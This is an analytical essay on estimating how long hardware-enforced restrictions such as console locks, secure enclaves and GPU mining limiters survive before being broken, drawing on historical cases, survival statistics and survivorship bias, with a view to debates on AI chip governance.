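# Estimating how long hardware restrictions last and what they cost to break, from an incomplete historical record

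## What the record of broken hardware restrictions contains

A hardware restriction is a limit on what a device may do that its hardware enforces against whoever holds the device. An early example is the chip in the 1985 Nintendo Entertainment System that kept the console from running unlicensed cartridges. Prado's *Breaking the console* traces the history of such restrictions from that chip to current machines. A break occurs when a restriction stops holding. Hobbyists, pirates and academic researchers have broken many restrictions, some within days of launch. The dates of those breaks form a historical record from which one can try to estimate how long a new restriction will last and what it will cost to defeat.

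People cite the record in debates on AI chips because some proposals for governing AI depend on restrictions built into the chips, which would have to hold against their owners for years. A government could not count on such restrictions if people usually break them quickly and cheaply.

### Five kinds of restriction

The locked games console is the most familiar case. Microsoft relied on a single security system to keep copied games, unlicensed programs and the free operating system Linux off its first Xbox, released in 2001. Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* gives the commercial reason: Microsoft lost money on the hardware and meant to earn it back on games. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020) argues that console makers in general profit from subsidising the hardware and controlling what runs on it, because buyers notice the purchase price more than the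 total they will eventually spend.

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System, developed in mid-1996, and compliant players held the keys to decrypt them, as a US appeals court explained in *Corley* (2001). Someone who owned a player could watch a disc but not copy it. In late 1999 hackers wrote DeCSS, a program that got round the system, and the studios sued in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*.

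A pay-television card does a similar job for a broadcast. The satellite company scrambles its signal, and each subscriber buys a card that decrypts it. Courthouse News reported on pirates who had learned to reprogram or replace the cards of the American broadcaster DirecTV. Such piracy was lucrative, and Kuhn concluded in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they saw a million dollars of profit in it. This is an experienced researcher's rule of thumb, not a measured time. Kuhn also told operators to plan from the start for replacing keys and cards, so a pay-television system may be broken and restored several times, with no single date on which it was broken for good.

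Trusted execution environments, or secure enclaves, are protected areas of a processor, usually in a server held by a cloud company. When a customer runs a program there, the processor keeps the company from reading the data and can sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes three attacks from autumn 2025, the last of which defeated the newest protections of all three major chipmakers. All three attacks need physical access to the server. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), but Schneier says physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. Whether the attacks broke the restriction depends on which account of its purpose one accepts.

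Unlike the other restrictions, the hash-rate limiter slows a use down without forbidding it. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the aim was to leave the cards for gamers. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware kept the limit from being removed. About a month later it published a test driver that accidentally removed the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia still extended the limiter to newly made cards of three other models, which Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* would ship from late May. Outside programmers then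 recovered part of the lost speed. The mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock for some cards in May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

### Steil's table

The best-known attempt to compare such cases is by Michael Steil, a member of the Xbox Linux Project. He showed it in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (2007), a talk he gave with Felix Domke on 28 December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. He published an updated version in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010).

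A device that requires signed software runs only code carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. A hypervisor is a layer beneath the operating system that controls what the operating system can access. eFuses are tiny fuses in the chip that an update permanently burns to stop the owner from reinstalling older software. The PlayStation 3's "isolated SPU" is a processor core that the rest of the machine cannot inspect. Homebrew is hobbyist software that the manufacturer has not authorised.

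| Device | Year | Security features | Time to hack | Motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | ? | ? | Piracy | None listed |
| dbox2 (pay-television receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux | Pay-television decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted boot | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed boot, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
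| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux | None listed |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | Signed boot and programs | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed boot and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, eFuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed boot and programs, hypervisor, eFuses, isolated SPU | 2007: "not yet"; 2010: 4 years | 2010: piracy, homebrew | None listed in 2007 |
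| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted boot | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy of Apple's Front Row software |
| iPhone | 2007 | 2007: ?; 2010: signed and encrypted boot and programs | 2007: 1 month; 2010: 11 days | Homebrew; 2010 also SIM-lock (the tie to one phone network) | 2010: piracy |
| iPad (added 2010) | 2010 | Signed and encrypted boot and programs | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |

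Steil compiled these rough figures for a conference slide. He dates the PlayStation 2 to 1999, whereas Prado gives 2000. For the PlayStation 3, he writes "4 years" in the table and "about three and a half years" in the text above it.

In December 2010, the hacking group fail0verflow presented its own break of the PlayStation 3 and included the table in its slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). Steil came on stage to explain the table. He replaced the four years for the PlayStation 3 with 12 months, counting from when Sony closed the machine to Linux, a starting date that people still dispute. The four-year figure spread more widely. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported four years for the PlayStation 3, under a year for the Xbox 360 and one month for the Wii, without explaining how anyone had measured them.

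### Three claims drawn from it

Steil's main conclusion was that no popular system that ran only approved software had ever gone unhacked. People who repeat this claim tend to leave out a condition he attached. Sony at first let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, and Steil thought the console might never have been hacked if Sony had continued to allow this. On his account, capable hobbyists break these systems because they want to run their own code, and a manufacturer can remove much of that motive by giving them a permitted way to do it.

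The claim fits all 13 rows of the 2010 table, but it is hard to see what would count against it. Steil never defines "popular", and a device that stayed unbroken could be excluded as obscure, too new, or open to Linux. He also wrote that nobody had hacked any device in the table to run copied games, although his own first row gives piracy as the motive for the PlayStation 2. By December 2010 he was making an exception for that row, according to the transcript of Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010). Several readers of his post insisted that piracy had motivated most of the other hacks too.

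Steil also saw "a pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a security system and the time it took to hack. Among the devices hacked by 2007, the Xbox 360 had the longest list of security features and lasted 12 months, while the Wii had little more than an encrypted boot and lasted one. Steil named the GameCube as an exception. It was weakly protected but also lasted 12 months, because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The rows from 2010 weaken the pattern. The iPhone and iPad had protections at least as extensive on paper as those of the first Xbox, but they were hacked in 11 days and one day, compared with four months for the Xbox. The iPad ran the iPhone's operating system, so hackers had a head start. Another problem is that Steil graded the security systems himself, in shades of red, when he already knew how long each had lasted.

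The remaining claim was that hackers were breaking device restrictions faster, probably because more people had taken an interest in hacking. Of the four devices in the 2007 table that had launched in 2006 or 2007, three had been broken within about a month. This suggests a trend, but a device launched in 2007 could only appear in a December 2007 table with a short time or, if it was still unbroken, no time. Comparing the completed times of old and new devices therefore leaves out the new devices that had not yet been broken. The mix of products was also shifting from consoles towards phones and media players.

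### Reading the incomplete entries

Statisticians have standard tools for data on how long things last, mostly developed for patients and machine parts. If T is the time from a device's launch to its break, the survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, which is the chance that a restriction is still unbroken at age t. It starts at 1 and never rises. Steil's claims can be stated in terms of S(t). If every popular locked device falls, S(t) eventually reaches zero for such devices. If better security takes longer to hack, the curve for well-protected devices lies above the curve for weakly protected ones. If devices are falling faster, the curve for recent launches lies below the curve for old ones.

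The hazard is the rate at which restrictions still standing at a given age are broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 consoles have unbroken restrictions at the start of their seventh month, and 2 of those restrictions are broken during that month. The hazard at that age is 2/20, or 10 percent a month. Restrictions broken earlier are not counted. A restriction with a constant hazard of 10 percent a month would have a 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, chance of surviving its first year.

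In practice, hazards are rarely constant. If Steil is right about the PlayStation 3, its hazard was very low while Sony allowed Linux and rose after September 2009, when Sony began selling a model without that option. The GameCube's hazard would have risen once hackers had finished with the Xbox.

The "not yet" beside the PlayStation 3 in 2007 is a right-censored observation. The console had lasted a little over a year when Steil gave his talk, and nobody could know how much longer it would last. The correct reading in 2007 was "more than a year", and the console's later history confirmed this. Dropping the row would discard the most durable device in the sample and make restrictions look weaker than they are. Entering the console's age at the time would treat it as if it had been broken on the day of the talk.

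An interval-censored observation is one where the break lies between two known dates. Steil's entry for the iPod, "under 12 months", is an example, since the break could have come in the first week or the fiftieth. The question mark beside the PlayStation 2 is another. Steil lists a motive for the hack, so the console had been broken by December 2007, at an age between zero and about eight years. Entries in whole months are also intervals, though narrower ones. The iPhone entry changed from "1 month" to "11 days" between versions, a small correction for most purposes but a large one for comparing devices that were broken within weeks.

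### Missing columns

Steil did not record costs. The closest thing to a price is Domke's guess, in a comment under Steil's post, that the equipment for a well-known early Xbox hack had cost less than $200. That figure excludes the hacker's labour and whatever other people spent on failed attempts. Guesses about cost can also be badly wrong. Chuang and colleagues built equipment for under $1,000 to do a job that earlier work had priced at around $170,000.

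The table also has one row per device, although a device can have several restrictions. Domke noted in the same comments that Steil had ignored a 2006 hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive, which let owners play copied games but not run their own programs. He thought it might deserve its own row.

The record contains no private breaks, which a group, firm or state holds without disclosing. Steil could date only breaks that had become public. One commenter alleged that an early Xbox hack had circulated among pirates for some time before its public release as a way to load Linux. If that was the hack behind the Xbox row, some people could get around the restriction before the four months were up. Likewise, the "not yet" for the PlayStation 3 in 2007 means only that nobody had publicly shown a break.

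## Deciding what counts as a break and when the clock starts

Steil gave two figures for how long the PlayStation 3 took to break, four years and 12 months, both from the same history. They differ because time to break depends on which dates someone chooses for time zero, when the count starts, and for the break itself. People have called at least six kinds of event "the break" and counted from at least four kinds of starting point, so a single device can have up to 24 times to break. An analyst who chooses among them after seeing the dates can make the same lock look weak or strong.

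### Candidate events

From the least damage to the most, the candidates are:

- Partial bypass. An owner gets round some of the restriction, or gets round it only some of the time.
- First unauthorised code. The device runs a program that the vendor never approved, if only once on somebody's workbench.
- Full control. An outsider's program runs with the device's highest privileges, so no remaining layer can overrule it.
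- A tool for ordinary users. People without special skill can buy or download something that works.
- Mass use. Some stated share of owners has actually used such a tool.
- A break that no update can repair. The flaw sits in a part that the vendor cannot change after sale, as with the 2026 attack on the Xbox One that Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) covers.

These events can happen in a different order. Xbox 360 owners were playing copied games before anyone had publicly run an unauthorised program on the console. PlayStation 3 owners could buy a piracy device months before anyone published the console's most important key. fail0verflow joked in its Chaos Communication Congress talk that this device had broken 20 percent of the security but allowed everything Sony wanted to prevent.

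Mass use is harder to date than the other five, because it requires a threshold and a count of users. The Nintendo Wii is a rare case with figures. By late 2010, fail0verflow's program for launching homebrew had a million users and Nintendo had sold about 73 million consoles, according to the slides by bushing and colleagues. That is 1.4 percent of all Wiis, or 3.3 percent of the roughly 30 million made before Nintendo fixed an early flaw. By either measure, homebrew had reached mass use by then if the threshold is 1 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. The user count leaves out people who only played copied games.

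### Candidate starting points

The design freeze is the date after which the maker can no longer change the hardware. It matters because methods of attack keep improving while the design stays the same. Companies seldom publish this date. The closest substitute in the cases so far is mid-1996 for DVD encryption, which is the date of the scheme rather than of any particular player.

Launch is the date a device first goes on sale to the public. It is easy to look up and exists even for devices that nobody has broken. But time counted from launch may include months when no capable person was trying to break the device.

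Counting from the first serious attempt would remove those idle months, but attempts are hard to date. For the Xbox 360 there is at least a report from a month after launch, CDRinfo's *Mod Chip of Xbox360 to Be Released* (2005), which quoted hackers who promised a working chip within weeks. For the PlayStation 3 the accounts conflict. Sony later told a court that hackers had been trying since the console's release in 2006, whereas George Hotz, the first person to announce a hack of it, said he had started in the summer of 2009, according to Digital Trends' *PlayStation 3 Hacked By iPhone Jailbreaker George Hotz*. The dates are also biased toward successful attempts, because people usually describe when they started after they have succeeded. Failed attempts leave few dates, so many of the restrictions that held would have no time zero.

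The last candidate is the removal of a permitted use, which is the basis of Steil's 12-month figure. It applies only to devices whose makers allowed a use and later withdrew it. Even if Steil is right about hackers' motives, an analyst who resets the clock for the PlayStation 3 has to look for similar changes in every other device on the list, including those that were never broken.

### The PlayStation 3

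Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with OtherOS, an option to install Linux, but restricted Linux's access to the graphics chip. Some users found a way around that limit, which Sony closed with an update. Hardly anyone counts this partial bypass as a break.

In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer model without OtherOS. Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone, announced his hack the following January. He had gained control over the whole memory after five weeks of work, according to The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010). But his method took about 15 minutes, often failed, and was not yet available to anyone else. The fail0verflow team later called it an academic hack because it needed awkward hardware and nobody knew quite what to do with the result. Sony responded by removing OtherOS from the older consoles too, in an update scheduled for 1 April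 2010. Its announcement, *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), cited "security concerns". Owners could refuse the update and keep Linux, but they would lose access to the online services.

In August 2010 a company began selling PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that let PS3 owners run copied games and homebrew. Sony quickly won a temporary ban in Australia, as GamesIndustry.biz's *PS3 modchip banned in Australia* reported. The ban became permanent in early September, a day after a free equivalent called PSGroove appeared, according to Exophase's *PS Jailbreak Deemed Illegal By Australian Court* (2010). The dongle ran copied games without defeating the hypervisor or the protected processor core, because neither of them stopped copied games.

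Sony fixed the hole within weeks. On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow showed that a mistake in Sony's digital signatures let outsiders calculate private signing keys and use them to make programs that the console accepted as Sony's own. The team still lacked some keys, including the one for the hypervisor. Hotz published the console's "root key" on 2 January 2011. He released modified system software on 8 January and signing tools the next day. These dates come from Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011).

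The table gives times in whole calendar months from three starting points, so any entry may be off by up to a month. It also includes two later events that are relevant to repair.

| Event | Date | Months from launch (Nov 2006) | Months from the slim model (Sept 2009) | Months from removal on older consoles (Apr 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz announces his hack | Jan 2010 | 38 | 4 | −3 |
| PSJailbreak goes on sale | Aug 2010 | 45 | 11 | 4 |
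| Free equivalent appears | Sept 2010 | 46 | 12 | 5 |
| fail0verflow shows the signing-key failure | Dec 2010 | 49 | 15 | 8 |
| Hotz publishes the root key and tools | Jan 2011 | 50 | 16 | 9 |
| Bootloader key leaks | Oct 2012 | 71 | 37 | 30 |
| Homebrew reaches the last models | Apr 2019 | 149 | 115 | 108 |

Steil's figure of 12 months, counted from the release of the slim model, fits the dongle and its free copies. It does not fit the signing-key failure, which came after 15 months, even though he gave the figure at the talk where fail0verflow revealed that failure. "Four years" has also referred to two different events. Steil had already used it in his 2010 post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*, which ends with the August dongle, so he was rounding up from 45 months. GamesIndustry.biz used the same figure for the December talk, which came at 49 months.

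The entry is negative because Hotz announced his hack before Sony took OtherOS away from existing owners. That removal cannot be time zero for his hack and may have been a consequence of it. The September date has a similar but smaller problem, because Hotz's "summer" may have begun before the slim model went on sale, though Steil maintained that it came after. Whether OtherOS had been protecting the console is a separate question about motives, and a time zero that depends on the answer is a poor basis for collecting data.

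Observers twice described the damage as more or less beyond repair. In December 2010 GamesIndustry.biz thought it would be "almost impossible" for Sony to put things right, but firmware 3.60 then did so for most owners. It plugged most known holes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again*, and owners who wanted to keep running their own software had to stay on older firmware and give up the online network. SiliconANGLE's *PlayStation 3 Low Level Decryption Codes Leaked, Console Hackers Descend* (2012) dates hackers' release of the bootloader key to October 2012. Every PlayStation 3 needs that key to read any update, and Sony could not revoke it. But the key only let outsiders read Sony's software, not sign their own, so consoles with firmware 3.56 or later still refused unofficial programs, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* explained. The security specialist Nate Lawson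 told reporters that Sony still had plenty of options.

The last PlayStation 3 models, which had never run firmware older than 3.60, could not run homebrew until 28 April 2019, the date of *PS3HEN along with an offline loader released* (2019). Those models went on sale years after 2006, so they took less time to break than the 149 months in the table, which measures how long it took until every version of the console had been broken.

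### The Xbox 360

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in November 2005. The chip that hackers had promised in December had still not appeared in March 2006, when a group released a video of a copied game running on a console with altered disc-drive software. Engadget's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hacked* (2006) noted that the group had not released the software and that the console would still run only signed, unmodified programs. Another hacker released a working version in mid-May for one of the two makes of drive, according to Hackaday's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hack* (2006). Software for the other make followed on 15 June, though Gear Live's *Second Xbox 360 Firmware Hack Released* (2006) said it covered only one version of that drive, with another to come.

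Microsoft did not accept that this was a break. It said that "the core security system has not been broken", while conceding that people might play illegally copied games (Williamson, 2006). The fail0verflow team also left the drives out of its 2010 account, saying that it did not care about piracy and wanted to run its own code. In January 2011, Sony took a similar line to Microsoft's, telling the court that its protections had "largely thwarted" hackers until a few days earlier. Four months before, it had gone to court in Australia to stop the sale of a device that ran copied games. Each of these parties picked the event that suited its own concerns or its case. An analyst would do better to start from what the restriction forbids. The Xbox 360 forbade both copied games and unauthorised programs, and those two prohibitions failed on different dates.

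The Xbox 360's prohibition on unauthorised programs failed in the winter of 2006 to 2007. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) gives an unusually full timeline. The discoverers had unsigned code running with full privileges on 16 November 2006, demonstrated it publicly on 30 December and gave Microsoft the details on 3 January. Microsoft released a fix on 9 January, and the discoverers published everything on 28 February. The time from launch to break is 12 months if the private success counts as the break, which is the figure Steil entered, 13 if the demonstration does and 15 if publication does.

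The same timeline contains a much shorter figure. Microsoft introduced the flaw in a version of the system software dated 31 October 2006, 11 months after the console's release, and the discoverers had a working attack 16 days later. The restriction therefore lasted 12 months if the clock starts with the product's release, or 16 days if it starts with the software version. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for estimating how long a new console will hold, and the second for judging how safe it is to keep updating a device already in use.

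The flaw existed in only two software versions, but according to *Reset Glitch Hack*, every known way of running unsigned code on the console before 2011 depended on getting one of those versions to run. A 2009 method did this on many consoles until Microsoft blocked it on newer ones.

In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli released a hardware attack that did not need the old versions. l33tdawg (2011), in *Xbox 360 claimed to be permanently hacked*, relayed the claim that no software update could block it. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) reported that the attack worked on all models, with about a 25 percent chance of success per try, or four tries on average. But the release notes, as reproduced in *Xbox 360 reset glitch hack new homebrew* (2011), excluded the console's earliest circuit board and promised support for another board later, so "all models" in a headline is weak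 evidence of an attack's scope.

Meanwhile, Microsoft responded to copied games without fixing the vulnerability. In 2007, according to CDRinfo, it began to detect consoles with altered drives of any make and ban them from its online service. The bans imply that a fair number of people were using the hack, but without a count of them, the date of mass use remains unknown.

### A limit that fails by degrees

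A restriction on speed, such as Nvidia's mining limiter, which the company called Lite Hash Rate, can fail by 10 percent or by 90. Let r be the restricted speed as a share of full speed, and u the speed after a bypass. The share of the restriction that the bypass removes is

b = (u − r) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, which is roughly Nvidia's setting, a card that still mines at half speed has b = 0, and a card restored to full speed has b = 1.

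Outsiders made their first big advance in August 2021, when the mining program NBMiner brought limited cards to roughly 70 percent of full speed. By the formula, this removed (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 40 percent, of the restriction, though people called it a 70 percent unlock. NiceHash's full unlock of May 2022 brought b to 1 on the cards it covered.

An analyst has to choose a threshold for b. Outsiders took 6 months from the February 2021 launch to make a clear gain and 15 months to remove the restriction completely. With a threshold of one half, the entry is interval-censored, because mining programs improved gradually between August 2021 and May 2022 and crossed the threshold somewhere between 6 and 15 months after launch. A threshold based on miners' profits might be closer to what Nvidia cared about, but changes in the price of Ethereum would then move the date of the break even if no one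 made further progress against the restriction.

Nvidia's own faulty test driver disabled the limit after one month, without any attack. This is still a failure for a government that relies on a restriction, but it provides almost no evidence of how long attackers need. It makes sense to record the case and mark its cause.

### A restriction that fell repeatedly

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a secure enclave, with its Skylake processors in August 2015. In early 2017, researchers used one enclave to spy on another and recover a secret key. Intel held that programmers were responsible for guarding against this type of leak. The Foreshadow attack of August 2018 was harder to dismiss because it extracted the keys behind SGX's attestations, which let an attacker vouch for an enclave that was not genuine. Intel issued updates and replaced the keys. Researchers then published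 Plundervolt in December 2019, SGAxe in June 2020 and ÆPIC Leak in August 2022, and Intel issued updates against each.

If we gave SGX a single time to break, it would be 36 months, the time to Foreshadow. That figure is of little help to a customer who rented a patched server in 2021. SGX's breaks are recurrent events, in which the same unit can fail, return to service and fail again. The natural way to describe such data is to measure the gaps between failures, here 36, 16, 6 and 26 months, and summarize them as a rate. Four breaks in 84 months is an average of one every 21 months. These are only the best-known attacks, so a complete list would give a shorter average.

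How long each break stays open also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three fixes took two months to reach customers' machines. The restriction would then have been in force for 78 of the 84 months, or 93 percent of the time. A customer who can tolerate occasional exposure might accept that. But if the restriction guards a secret that must never leak, it has failed at the first break, even if that break is later fixed.

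The gaps are also not independent of each other. Hotz told The Register that hackers could decrypt each new version of the iPhone's software right away because they already had exploits for the old one. He thought the PlayStation 3 had been harder because Sony put in all its security at once. So an analyst should not treat four breaks of one product like breaks of four unrelated products.

The two consoles also produced recurrent events, but owners who wanted to run copied games had good reason not to install the fixes. Microsoft closed its hypervisor flaw ten days after the public demonstration, but only on consoles whose owners accepted the new version. Cloud customers, by contrast, want the fix and can refuse to use a server that lacks it.

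### Four cases under four definitions

The next table gives months from launch for each case. The limiter's row ignores Nvidia's own accident.

| Restriction | First partial bypass | Full control or complete removal | Tool for ordinary owners | Break no update can repair | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | 38 | 50 | 45 | 71 | 33 |
| Xbox 360 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 69 | 65 |
| Lite Hash Rate | 6 | 15 | 6 | None recorded | 9 |
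| Intel SGX | 18 | 36 | No clear date | 122, if physical attacks count | 104 |

Several entries are open to dispute. The 71 months for the PlayStation 3 ends when the bootloader key was exposed, but that key could not unlock consoles with newer firmware. For SGX, "full control" means the theft of attestation keys. Its 122 months ends with the physical attacks of autumn 2025, which compromised server chips much newer than the 2015 design.

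The choice of column changes the conclusions. The median of the four cases is 12 months for a first partial bypass and 25.5 months for full control. The choice also affects comparisons between devices. Owners of the PlayStation 3 waited more than seven times as long for a piracy tool as owners of the Xbox 360, but the two consoles took almost the same time to reach a break beyond repair, at 71 and 69 months respectively. If the PlayStation 3's clock starts with the slim model, Hotz's hack came after 4 months, and the console looks weaker than the Xbox 360, which lasted 13 months before somebody demonstrated full control.

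### A coding rule

The rule below settles these choices in advance. Other rules would be defensible, but it is important to write one down before looking up any dates and apply it to every case.

- Event: the first time someone outside the vendor makes the device do what the restriction forbids. Each forbidden use gets its own row, as Domke suggested for the Xbox 360's disc drive. For a limit on speed or quantity, the event is the removal of half the limit. Accidents by the vendor go in a separate column.
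- Scope: the hardware and software revisions that the break covers. A second date records when every revision sold up to then had fallen, and it stays open if that has not happened.
- Repairability: the date of any fix, and whether the fix binds owners who do not want it. A break counts as unrepairable only if the vendor has failed to close it for two years, an arbitrary period that would have prevented the premature verdict of December 2010. After a fix, a new row begins, with its own clock.
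- Evidence: a public demonstration, publication or sale that a later release or an independent account confirms. Promises and interviews do not count. Earlier private dates, such as 16 November 2006 for the Xbox 360, go in a column of their own.
- Time zero: the first public sale of a device with the restriction. Design freezes, known attempts and removals of a permitted use are extra dated entries, so that anyone who prefers another clock can subtract.

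Under this rule, the Xbox 360 lasted 4 months against copied games and 13 against unauthorised programs. The PlayStation 3 lasted 45 months against both, because Hotz's January 2010 announcement came without a public demonstration and so doesn't count as a break. The PlayStation 3's row records OtherOS as a change at 34 months. The Lite Hash Rate limiter lasted between 6 and 15 months. SGX kept an enclave's data secret for 18 months and its attestation trustworthy for 36. Further rows cover the attacks that followed each fix.

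## Listing the restrictions that fell and those that did not

The coding rule dates the break in each listed case, but it doesn't determine which cases to list. A console that hackers break into within a month gets headlines, a conference talk and a row in Steil's table. A device that stays locked for ten years and then goes out of production usually gets none of these. An estimate based on the cases people remember is therefore likely to include too large a share of failures.

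### Wald's missing aircraft

The usual illustration of this problem is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which advised the American military during the Second World War. In the story, officers wanted to armour the parts of returning bombers that had the most holes. Wald told them to armour the parts with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds little evidence that this exchange took place, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague, later confirmed that the military had leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts and that Wald had allowed for the planes that never returned.

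The memoranda are more useful than the story, because they show what information the correction requires. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) gives the example of a raid by 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 are lost, and nobody knows how many hits they took. An analyst who saw only the returning planes would find that all 60 damaged planes had survived, and might conclude that hits are harmless.

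Let q be the probability that a plane survives a hit. Wald assumed for this example that q is the same for every hit and that enemy fire caused every loss. A plane due to take i hits then returns with probability q^i, so the 32 planes that came back with one hit represent 32/q planes due to take one, the 20 with two hits represent 20/q², and so on. Together they must account for the 80 planes that did not return untouched:

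32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down. Wald could work this out only because he knew that 400 planes had set out. Without that number, the data on the 380 returning planes would fit any value of q. Analysts applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars before anyone had formally published it.

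People record the hardware restrictions that were broken and forget the ones that held. Survivorship bias usually works the other way, with the failures left out, but in both cases the record doesn't show how many there were to begin with.

### How far a lopsided list misleads

Suppose a share u of all restrictions is unbroken. A broken restriction gets onto the analyst's list with probability a, and an unbroken one with probability b. The share of the list that is unbroken is then

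ub / (ub + (1 − u)a)

If 40 of 100 restrictions are unbroken, u = 0.4. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the list will contain 54 of the 60 broken restrictions and 8 of the 40 unbroken ones, so about 13 percent of the listed restrictions will be unbroken. Someone who reads the list will think that about 87 percent of restrictions fall, when the true figure is 60 percent.

The odds that a restriction on the list is unbroken equal the true odds multiplied by b/a, so the bias depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An analyst who knew that ratio could recover the true odds. For example, 8/54 multiplied by 0.9/0.2 gives 2/3, or an unbroken share of 40 percent.

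The estimate from Steil's table depends on the ratio, which nobody knows. In 2007 the table listed 12 devices, and only the PlayStation 3 was unbroken. If Steil was equally likely to list broken and unbroken devices, the best guess for the true unbroken share is 1/12, or 8 percent. The estimate rises to 29 percent with the ratio from the example above, and to 65 percent if he was 20 times as likely to list a broken device as an unbroken one. By 2010 all 13 devices in the table had been broken. A list with no unbroken devices fits almost any value of u if b is small enough, so it cannot by itself show that every device eventually gets broken.

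Fast breaks probably also get listed more often than slow ones, because they make better news. The Nintendo Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, and reports of a hack appeared almost at once, including Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* (2025). It was a minor exploit that ran some custom code on top of the operating system. Racinowska's *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1* called it "a tiny crack in the surface". A much more capable hack arrived 16 months after launch. Parreno (2026) described that as a record in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, although six consoles in Steil's table had fallen sooner. Someone who collected times to break from headlines would have two very short entries for a console that lasted longer than most.

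### Bernstein's 69 cryptosystems

The remedy is a sampling frame, a full list of the relevant restrictions made without regard to whether they fell. The analyst first sets a rule for what belongs on the list, then lists everything that meets it, including the dull cases, and only then looks up outcomes. Ready-made frames are rare in this field, although the list of PC games sold with the anti-piracy system Denuvo comes close to one.

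The best model for such a list comes from cryptography. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature systems that quantum computers could not break. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, took all 69 and counted how many had failed by 1 November 2023. He chose a famous pool because assembling his own would have let him pick the cases that gave an interesting answer.

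He compared three overlapping groups, each defined by something that had already happened in the competition. He counted a system as broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken, so his failure rates are lower bounds.

| Group | Systems | Broken by November 2023 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
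| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not publicly broken during round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 in January 2019 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Bernstein tested these results against the hypothesis that each system had a 10 percent chance of failing, which he thought an optimist might expect. All three groups failed significantly more often than that. If the hypothesis were true, 10 or more failures among 28 systems would happen about once in 4,100 tries, and 12 or more among 48 about once in 450. The chance of 33 or more among 69 is far smaller.

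The 48 systems in the middle row were those left after cryptographers had spent more than a year attacking all the submissions in public and had broken the other 21. These survivors failed at about half the rate of the whole pool, but 25 percent of them were still broken within five years. Bernstein also points out that any filter that removes every known failure has a perfect record when it is applied, and that further failures appear only as attackers keep working. NIST kept one system, SIKE, for the fourth round a few weeks before researchers broke it. A recently launched device with no known breaks is in a similar position.

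NIST's own choices did no better than the plain filter. NIST selected 10 of the 12 systems that later failed and only 18 of the 36 that did not. Bernstein calculated that if NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, the probability of at least 10 failures among its picks and at most 12 overall would have been below 1 percent, whatever the underlying failure rate. That test somewhat favors his conclusion. Under a more common test, which takes the 12 failures as given, a random pick would include at least 10 of them about 4 percent of the time.

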